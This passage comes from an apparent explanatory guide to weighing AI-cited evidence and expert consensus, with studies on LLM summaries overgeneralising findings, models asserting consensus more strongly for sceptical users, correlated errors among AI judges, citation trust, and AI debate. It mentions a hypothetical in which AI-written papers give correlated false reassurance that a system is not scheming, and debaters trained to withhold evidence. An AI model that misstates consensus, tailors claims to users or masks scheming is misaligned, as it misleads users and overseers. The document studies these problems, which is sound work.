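Omissions are harder to interpret. If the encyclopedia did not mention kidney stones, additive Q might be harmless, or nobody might have written about it. Suppose an encyclopedia mentions such a risk 30% of the time when the risk is real and 2% of the time when it is not. An omission is then about 0.71 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not (0.70/0.98), so the judge's probability should fall from 0.2 to about 0.15. If the risk were instead missing from a specialist database that lists 95% of real risks, the probability would fall from 0.2 to about 0.01.

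A widely used reference work passes the same errors to all its users, so a colleague or an AI that relied on an entry adds no evidence by agreeing with it. Experts can share errors too, so their consensus may be weaker evidence than it appears.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his result for a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

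Members are independent if knowing whether one is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. They can lack this independence even if they never influence each other. In *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, Dietrich gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Even advisers who never spoke to each other held the same economic theories and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets, so they were likely to be wrong together.

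Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members judge from the same evidence in all courtroom cases and in many expert panels. A larger panel can interpret that evidence more reliably, but it cannot make misleading evidence accurate. If the evidence misleads people in one case out of ten, even a panel of thousands will be wrong about one time in ten.

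If we apply the theorem separately to cases with good evidence and cases with misleading evidence, the votes within each group may well be independent. But the theorem also assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the misleading cases each member is more likely to be wrong.

A simple formula estimates how much shared error costs. If n experts are equally reliable and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is

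n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means the experts' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. Twenty experts with a ρ of 0.3 count as about three independent experts (20/6.7). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

The formula is exact for averages. Suppose each expert estimates how much additive Q raises the risk of kidney stones, and the variance of each estimate (the average squared size of its error) is σ². The average of n estimates has variance σ²/n if the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n if they are correlated. The formula gives the smaller number of independent experts whose average would have the same variance as the correlated group's. If a typical expert is off by 10 percentage points, the average of twenty experts is typically off by 2.2 points if their errors are independent and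 5.8 points if ρ is 0.3. For yes-or-no votes the formula is only a guide, since a majority's accuracy also depends on how errors cluster among three or more experts.

The judge will not know the value of ρ for the medical society's committee. The formula also does not measure how good each opinion is. When members discuss the evidence and check each other's work, their opinions may become both more similar and more accurate. A committee that the formula treats as equivalent to three independent opinions can therefore be much more accurate than three people working separately.

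### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller (2013) describes a 1956 report by the U.S. National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who wrote it disagreed sharply about safe doses. They concealed this partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty, so their apparent unanimity gave readers no reason to believe the report.

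Miller, a philosopher, proposes that outsiders treat a consensus as evidence when shared knowledge best explains it. He sets three conditions to rule out luck, shared bias and tactical agreement, and a group can meet each to varying degrees.

The members must mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence, which he calls social calibration. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document that left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings. The members don't have to agree fully on interpretation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations, so they can reach a consensus on the theory's predictions.

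Miller also requires apparent consilience, meaning that several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. For additive Q, the evidence might come from animal experiments, clinical trials and hospital records. The claim about β amyloid that Greenberg traced would fail this test because most authors ignored the six papers with contrary data.

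Miller's last condition, social diversity, guards against a single interest paying for evidence that only seems varied. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. If a reader then learns that tobacco companies funded all of this research, the companies' money becomes a better explanation for the agreement than knowledge, even though the evidence has not changed.

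One objection is that the diversity condition is too strict, since science produced good theories while excluding women and much of the world's population. Miller answers that a less diverse consensus can still count for something, but may have deserved less trust than it received. His example is biologists who overlooked the egg's active role in fertilisation because they pictured it as a passive partner. He also does not require unanimity. If each of 100 experts is 95% likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them do is only about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

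Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a group meets the conditions, which is perhaps the greater difficulty. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In Miller's account, several unrelated pressures supported the error. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids indefinitely than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize with Robin Warren. With hindsight we can see which of Miller's conditions the old consensus failed, but a patient reading about ulcers in 1980 would probably have thought that all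 the evidence pointed to acid.

### Can a lay person do the assessing?

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about outsiders. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that people who cannot follow scientific reasoning can still judge the scientists, and offers four things to look at:

1. **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people from those with no training, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers whose work others in the field rely on and, at the top, the field's leaders.
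2. **Honesty.** Warning signs include funding from someone with a stake in the answer, plagiarism, fabricated data and a habit of citing research that does not support the claim.
3. **Responsibility.** A responsible expert submits work to other experts, shares data and answers objections. In one of Anderson's examples, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this is no answer.
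4. **Consensus.** The lay person looks for surveys of experts, reviews of the published research and statements by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences.

Anderson advises people to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept their view even if a few dissent. She tests her criteria on global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can apply them easily.

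Global warming is a favourable example because scientists have surveyed each other about it and major academies have published their conclusions. There may be no survey about additive Q, and most schools do not teach the skills needed to find and read a dozen specialist papers. Lay people can also seldom detect invented data or a biased survey. Anderson's criteria work best for ruling out bad sources, such as an expert who works for the additive's manufacturer and never answers critics. They are less useful for choosing between two respectable groups.

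The ulcer case is a problem for Anderson too. A lay person who followed her advice in 1980 would have rejected the bacterial theory, because its supporters had lower status in the field. But most dissenters, unlike Barry Marshall, are wrong. Suppose, to invent a figure, that two in every hundred dissenters from a well-established consensus are right. Someone who always follows the consensus will then be wrong in two cases out of a hundred, compared with 98 for someone who always sides with the dissenter. Following the consensus is the better policy, provided that people treat it as strong evidence and keep some doubt.

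The dissenter's behaviour can help the judge decide how much doubt to keep. Marshall proposed that antibiotics would cure ulcers, which others could test. A dissenter who makes a testable prediction deserves another look when the results come in, unlike one who only repeats the claim.

### How an AI can misreport a consensus

When a person asks an AI what experts think about additive Q, the AI's account of their agreement may be wrong in several ways.

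The AI may overstate how certain the experts are or how widely they agree. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Most of the original texts reported single studies, but the same tendency could turn "the committee found limited evidence of harm" into "doctors agree that additive Q is harmful".

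How strongly a model asserts a consensus can also depend on how sceptical the user sounds. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) varied this in prompts about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and collected 135,000 responses from three small models. On climate change, Llama's model asserted the consensus roughly three times as strongly in response to the most sceptical prompts as to the least sceptical. The increase was less than half as large for Qwen's model, and Mistral's hardly changed. The scientific consensus was the same throughout, so a person who asked the Llama model neutrally would have received a weaker account of it than one who sounded sceptical. Larger models may behave differently.

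A model may also present a minority view as the consensus of its field. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models whether instruments called interferometers could detect an unusual kind of gravitational wave. They argue that working physicists learn which papers to disregard from years among other specialists, and that a model lacks this knowledge because it has only the text. A fringe paper can look much like a mainstream one. People judging such a claim can protect themselves by asking who holds the view and looking for a statement by a body that represents the field.

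Another problem is that old views stay in the literature. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to reconstruct what physicists have thought about high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. An early dominant explanation gave way to several competing ones as researchers discovered new materials. The models recovered much of this history, but the paper warns that they can inherit the literature's biases and that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect the truth. An AI that presented the early explanation as the current consensus would make the same kind of mistake as Copilot when it gave NATO's old membership.

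Language models can do well on narrower tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave models and specialists research papers on microbes that may cause cancer. The models did about as well as the specialists on multiple-choice questions about the papers, and GPT-5 agreed especially closely with the experts' consensus. An AI is probably more reliable when it reports what a particular committee wrote than when it summarises what "experts" believe. For additive Q, the judge should ask for the medical society's statement itself, check its date and see whether it records any dissent.

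### Why agreement among AI models is weak evidence

A judge who doubts one AI's answer might ask several others. If five models all say that additive Q is harmful, their agreement feels like a consensus. Researchers can test whether it is one by counting how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers and applying the effective-number formula.

Asking one model several times adds almost nothing. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, choose the better of two answers in 419 deliberately tricky cases. Its accuracy was 0.463 with one sample, 0.475 with a majority vote of three and 0.482 with a majority vote of five. All three are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the differences between them are small enough to be chance.

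Condorcet's theorem predicts that when independent voters are wrong more often than right, the majority becomes less accurate as the jury grows. With a single-vote accuracy of 0.463, it predicts an accuracy of about 0.44 for three votes and 0.43 for five. The actual accuracy barely changed because the votes were nearly identical. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax's models, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, and five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4 independent votes.

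Different models are more independent, but much less so than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors.

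| Panel of AI judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five samples of one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE* (2026)) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten open-weight judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had given it, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Panels of ten people, simulated from the same answers, were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

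Panels of models still have some use. In *SynthAVE*, a panel that labelled products for online shops did better than any of its members. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on a difficult general-knowledge test disagreed on 16% to 66% of its questions. But models can disagree often and still share many errors, as Kohli's did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that using models from different companies, or changing the prompt style or the random starting point of training, did not remove the shared errors.

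The same problem affects evidence that AI systems produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system writes ten research papers. Each gives evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails, and an overall assessment that treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

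Some invented figures show the size of the error. Suppose each paper is twice as likely to be reassuring if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the probability that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.999. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system would produce reassuring papers as readily as a safe one. The combined ratio is then only about 10, and the probability rises to 0.91. More papers that rely on the same theory cannot raise the ratio above 10.

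*Automated alignment is harder than you think* traces links between pieces of evidence to the training data and methods that AI systems share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the assumptions that researchers share. Some links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hidden. A group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, and a formula based on pairs would miss this. The paper adds that methods such as debate do not yet have a satisfactory way to combine uncertain, related pieces of evidence.

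For someone checking the claim about additive Q, disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent voters of the same ability would have been right on more than 99.9%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Different answers about the additive from several AI systems would therefore be an easily obtained and fairly good reason to go back to the trials.

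## Allowing for the judge's own beliefs and trust in citations

After tracing the sources on additive Q and weighing the medical society's statement, the judge still has to combine that evidence with a starting probability. That probability has been 0.2 so far, but a judge who started with a different one could read the same documents, reason just as correctly, and reach the opposite verdict.

### What a background belief does

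A background belief is one the judge held before seeing the AI's case. Among other things, it determines how far new evidence moves the judge. Suppose three people read the same sound trial, which found more kidney stones among people who ate additive Q and has a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Probability of harm before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 16 to 49 | 25% |
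| 20% | 1 to 4 | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The person who started at 2% still thinks the claim is probably false, which is reasonable. A second independent trial with the same result would raise this person's estimate to 84%.

The other job is to flag claims that deserve a closer look. Suppose again that in 20% of cases the AI would cite an article as showing harm whatever the article contained. Someone who thinks harm is only 2% likely expects a trial to find an increase 6.5% of the time (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05). After seeing the citation, this person should put the chance that the article shows no increase at 74%. Someone who started out thinking harm was 80% likely should put it at 10%. Readers therefore have more reason to open the source when a claim surprises them.

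A judge can easily count the same belief twice. The unopened citation has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for everybody, and the starting figure of 2% already includes the sceptic's doubt. A sceptic who also marks the citation down because its conclusion sounds wrong counts that doubt twice. Double counting can also favour a claim. If a judge started at 20% because of a magazine piece about the article the AI cites, that figure already includes some of the citation's evidence.

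Background beliefs can also be wrong, since people learn most of them from others, as doctors had learned the old account of ulcers.

### Trust in answers that have citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how much citations add to people's trust. In March 2024, 303 people each typed in ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the website showed each answer with no citations, one or five. For some people the citations linked to search results for that answer, and for others they were links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

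The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After an adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, citations raised the rating by 0.39, but that gain was 0.27 smaller when the citations were random. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but by their figures the gain from random citations was only about 0.13, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.09.

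The lower rating for random citations is puzzling, because for most answers people could not tell a random citation from a relevant one. A citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). Some of the difference may therefore reflect who happened to be in each group, especially as the analysis treated ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people. The gain of 0.39 is less certain for the same reason.

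People who checked a citation rated the answer lower. That doesn't show that checking reduced their trust because, as Ding and colleagues expected, people may check the answers they already doubt. When people checked an answer's random citations, they rated it about the same as an answer with no citations. But after checking a random citation, they did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower.

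A much larger experiment gives clearer evidence that useless links raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions about public affairs. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same for valid links as for broken or invented ones, and it was larger among people without a college degree. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, including one on inflation, but not for those on vaccines or climate change, perhaps because people had firmer views on those subjects. Li and Aral did not test whether people could tell true answers from false ones.

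Few people look at the links in ordinary use either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform it tested. Users were still highly satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate. Researchers seem nearly as trusting. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cited papers it suggested without reading them, and 80% of reviewers had never suspected a submission of containing fabricated references.

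People who check an AI's answer can still rely on the AI to do it. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) could look things up, but some who trusted the chatbot highly used it to check its own answer. Others mainly looked for agreement between sources, which is a poor test if the sources share an origin. Still, opening the sources seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking the sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still relied on it too much.

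### How research can strengthen a mistake

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people far more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For every question, a participant went through three steps:

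1. Give a probability for each answer.
2. Read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and give a new probability.
3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI chatbots, and give a final probability.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with GPT-4. Their confidence in its answers rose when they read them and again after they did their own research. This happened even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, though confidence rose less on those.

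Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not make them more accurate, and experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' written explanations suggest that people searched for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as support. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues also suggest that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in an answer, but an answer can contain several true statements about surgery and still recommend the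 wrong operation.

Finding nothing against a claim is some evidence for it, and the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to expose an error. Suppose the judge thinks GPT-4's answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search turns up an apparent contradiction 5% of the time when the answer is right. If a thorough search would expose a wrong answer 90% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and raises the probability to 97%. If a layperson's search would expose a wrong answer only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and the probability rises only to 78%. Twenty minutes of reading about an unfamiliar area of law is probably closer to the second case.

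The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the pattern persisted in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, about the same as the other participants. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, but another two scored 58% and 50%. Ten people are too few to show whether working without the AI's answer is better.

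The experiment has other limits. The participants were not experts, and the questions were hard and had only two possible answers each. Every participant in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so we cannot tell how much their confidence would have risen if they had started with a hunch of their own. GPT-4 is also an old model. With a more accurate AI, judges who simply agreed would be right more often, but the remaining errors could be harder to find.

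*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online to check a false story made people about 20% more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality pages. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), 96% of participants judged false headlines to be false before searching, and 80% did afterwards, though searching did help them recognise true headlines. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed Aslett and colleagues' data and found that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. Someone who types a false headline into a search engine may mostly find pages that repeat it.

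### One adviser or two

Two experiments compared consultancy with debate and recorded what the judges believed beforehand.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the advisers, who could cite reference material and answer the judges' questions over three rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

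Rahman and colleagues then split the consultancy results by whether the AI took the judge's side. When it argued for a wrong answer that the judge already favoured, the judge switched to the right answer only 19% of the time. When it argued against a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Judges changed their answers in about 60% of the sessions in which the AI opposed them, compared with about 14% when it agreed with them. These judges were easy to talk out of a belief, whether it was right or wrong, which seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues' statement that disagreement often triggered resistance.

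In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific topics on which most people have only weak views. For instance, a judge who believes that nobody has ever built a working supersonic airliner would probably also accept that the United States only funded exploratory research in the 1970s, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges could not look anything up.

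The five experiments involved 507 people, but the best-known result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and their average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, but accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

The table shows the share of correct answers before and after, according to what the judges believed at the start.

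| Experiment | Judges' general belief | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Correct | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mistaken | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

Every group did better after debate. The sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also improved with consultancy, and for them the 4.7-point advantage of debate could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues' results should also be read with caution. The people in their debate condition began ten points behind those in the consultancy condition and well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The gains within each belief group were not statistically significant on their own. Even after debate, judges who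 started with a mistaken general belief were wrong more often than right. No specialist had checked the statements the judges chose between.

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, described in the extended version of their paper, seems to point the other way. In it, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not reliably raise overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, compared with 75% for the model alone. The result probably differs from those of the other two experiments because GPT-3.5 had chosen its own answer and was usually right, so trusting it was a good policy, while the consultants in the other two were wrong half of the time. The opposing arguments did help people on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

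The evidence on AI judges conflicts too. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people like their human judges, including beliefs about COVID-19. It reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief, and its accuracy after debate fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. Being told to hold a belief may affect a judge quite differently from having held it for years, so these results are weak evidence about human judges.

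### Keeping a record of one's own beliefs

A judge can take some simple precautions, although none of these experiments tested them as a package:

1. **Write down a probability before reading the AI's answer.** Recchia and colleagues warn that even guessing what an AI will say can sway a judge, so it helps to do this early.
2. **Decide what would refute the claim, and look for that.** If additive Q is harmless, there may be a large trial that found no increase, or a regulator's review that considered kidney stones and dismissed them. The judge should also ask how likely the search was to find such evidence if it existed.
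3. **Compare the starting and final figures.** Moving from 20% to 80% implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. If all the judge has seen is an unopened citation worth 3.5, the references have had too much influence.
4. **Mark verdicts that rest on prior belief alone.** Suppose the AI's only link is dead. A judge who began at 80% will still accept the claim and one who began at 20% will still reject it, but neither verdict says anything about the AI's case. A developer who trains an AI on such verdicts rewards it for agreeing with its raters.

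The judge can also tell others how much the verdict depends on the starting probability. Someone who has the trial should think additive Q is probably harmful if they started above about 6%. For someone who has only the unopened citation, the threshold is about 22%, so a judge who started at 20% should still think the claim slightly more likely false than true.

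## Having an opposing AI attack the source

In a debate, a second AI takes on part of the work of checking the citations for additive Q. For it to expose a false appeal to authority, four things have to go right:

1. The opponent notices the defect.
2. The opponent improves its chance of winning by pointing the defect out.
3. The opponent turns the defect into a question that the judge can settle cheaply.
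4. The judge gives the result its proper weight.

The attack defeats the false appeal only if all four steps work. If each step worked 75% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 32% of the time.

Courts already depend on opponents in this way. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. When the people who file them do not check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including judges' own orders. Of these matters, 1,264 are from 2026. People in court do catch false citations, but a tracker can list only the errors that somebody caught, so it cannot measure how many they miss.

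### Defects the judge can see

How far the opponent gets depends on what it can put in front of the judge.

| Defect | What the opponent can show | Where the dispute usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated work | The cited volume and page, which contain something else | On the spot |
| Misattributed work | The passage that reports the real finding | On the spot, if the judge can open the text |
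| Selective quotation | The next sentence | On the spot, if the judge can open the text |
| Circular sourcing | A footnote or a copied misprint that leads back to the article | On the spot, if there is such a trace |
| Poor or planted source | Who wrote the page, and when | Often in one authority against another |
| False consensus | Contrary papers, or an expert body that disagrees | Usually in one authority against another |
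| Error the judge shares | Evidence for a view that the judge thinks is wrong | Often in a win for the wrong side |

A fabricated source is the easiest kind for an opposing AI to challenge. The opponent can ask for the document, as a judge working alone might, and the first AI loses the point if it cannot provide it.

The opponent has to do more work to expose misattribution. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It reliably caught cases that did not exist, but it found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain. Its combined score for completeness and accuracy, 55.0%, implies that only about two in five of the citations it flagged were faulty. An opponent that voiced every suspicion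 would waste the judge's time, so debate needs a penalty for false accusations as well as for false citations.

When the first AI quotes the article out of context, the opponent can quote the words that follow. The first AI may answer with another sentence from the same page, but the exchange must eventually end because the article is finite.

To expose circular sourcing, the opponent can point to the encyclopedia's footnote, or to a misprint that the article and the society share. The judge should then count the three sources as one, but this step is harder because a judge who feels deceived may reject all three.

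### Disputes between authorities

The opponent can often show that somebody put up a web page last week, as with the BBC journalist's hot dog ranking. It is much harder to show that an older page is wrong about food additives. If the first AI cites a medical society and the opponent cites a regulator that found no risk, the judge may confirm in two minutes that both statements are real, but still has to choose between them using the kind of evidence Goldman suggests novices use.

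A claimed consensus is especially hard to attack with single examples. The opponent produces a paper that found no harm, the first AI produces one that did, and the judge learns little about the other papers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a better procedure. Suppose there are 99 papers, and a debater, Alice, claims that most of them are correct and support her. She has to list the ones that do. If she lists 66 when no more than 49 qualify, at least 17 of her entries are false. Her opponent, Bob, picks an entry at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. Ten such picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

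If Alice lists only 50 of the 99, one false entry is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let Bob object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. This rule seems sensible for evidence that involves human judgement, but it does not help with papers that share an origin, since 66 papers from one laboratory would pass the count. Whoever draws up the list of 99 also has a lot of influence. The judge still has to decide whether the paper Bob picked is correct, which a lay person often cannot do.

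Errors that the judge shares are worse, because a failure at the fourth step undoes the second. In a hypothetical 1980 debate about the cause of stomach ulcers, an opponent with evidence for bacteria would probably have lost by presenting it, because the judge knew that doctors blamed acid. Over many such debates, training would teach the opponent to withhold such evidence. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, noting that one debater's argument may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They suggested using a majority vote of several judges, finding out which people judge better, or at least learning which questions people cannot judge.

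The judge may also go wrong for reasons unrelated to prior belief. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side of a debate extra jargon, length or faulty logic, or changed what it emphasised first. People's verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### When the answer to a citation is another citation

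Most of the opponent's objections are also testimony. Suppose the opponent says that the journal retracted the article on additive Q, and the first AI replies that the retraction notice concerned a different article with a similar title. The judge now has two conflicting claims about the retraction, both of them testimony. If every reply needs a source and every source needs someone to vouch for it, the debate could go on indefinitely.

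This regress stops when the judge can open a record. The publisher's page shows which article the notice names, so once the opponent has said where to look, the judge can check the page instead of taking the opponent's word. Irving and colleagues built a simple version of this into a game about a hidden photograph, in which each debater could reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could win by revealing it, so if Bob left it hidden, the judge could assume that Alice was telling the truth.

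A judge of citations could use the same rule and let each debater demand one look at one source. In most debates, the judge would then open at most two pages. Opening an article is less conclusive than revealing a pixel, which is part of the photograph itself, because the article shows only what the investigators wrote, and they may have been wrong.

The regress also stops when both debaters accept a source. If both agree that a regulator's register lists every trial of the additive, the judge can use it without investigating the regulator. Relying on it is reasonable only if the opponent would have gained by objecting to a bad register.

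Sometimes neither debater can show the judge the source. Suppose they disagree about whether members of the medical society's committee had ties to a rival manufacturer, and the committee's records are private. The judge can compare the two accounts or leave their estimate of the probability of harm unchanged. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. They also saw a danger that debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins. Testimony increases this danger, because a debater can object to almost any trial on the grounds that the judge has not seen the patients.

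### When neither debater objects

If an opponent doesn't attack a citation, that is evidence that the citation is sound, and the evidence is stronger when the opponent would expose a larger share of defective citations. Suppose the judge thinks a citation is 80% likely to be sound, and the opponent never attacks sound citations. If the opponent exposes 90% of defective ones, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, and raises the probability to 98%. If the opponent shares half of the errors behind the defective citations, and so exposes only 45% of them, the ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and the probability rises only to 88%.

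Two debaters are likely to share errors when they are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues had a good reason for using copies, since a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Two models from different companies would share fewer errors, although Kohli's nine models still shared many, but one of the two might be a much stronger debater.

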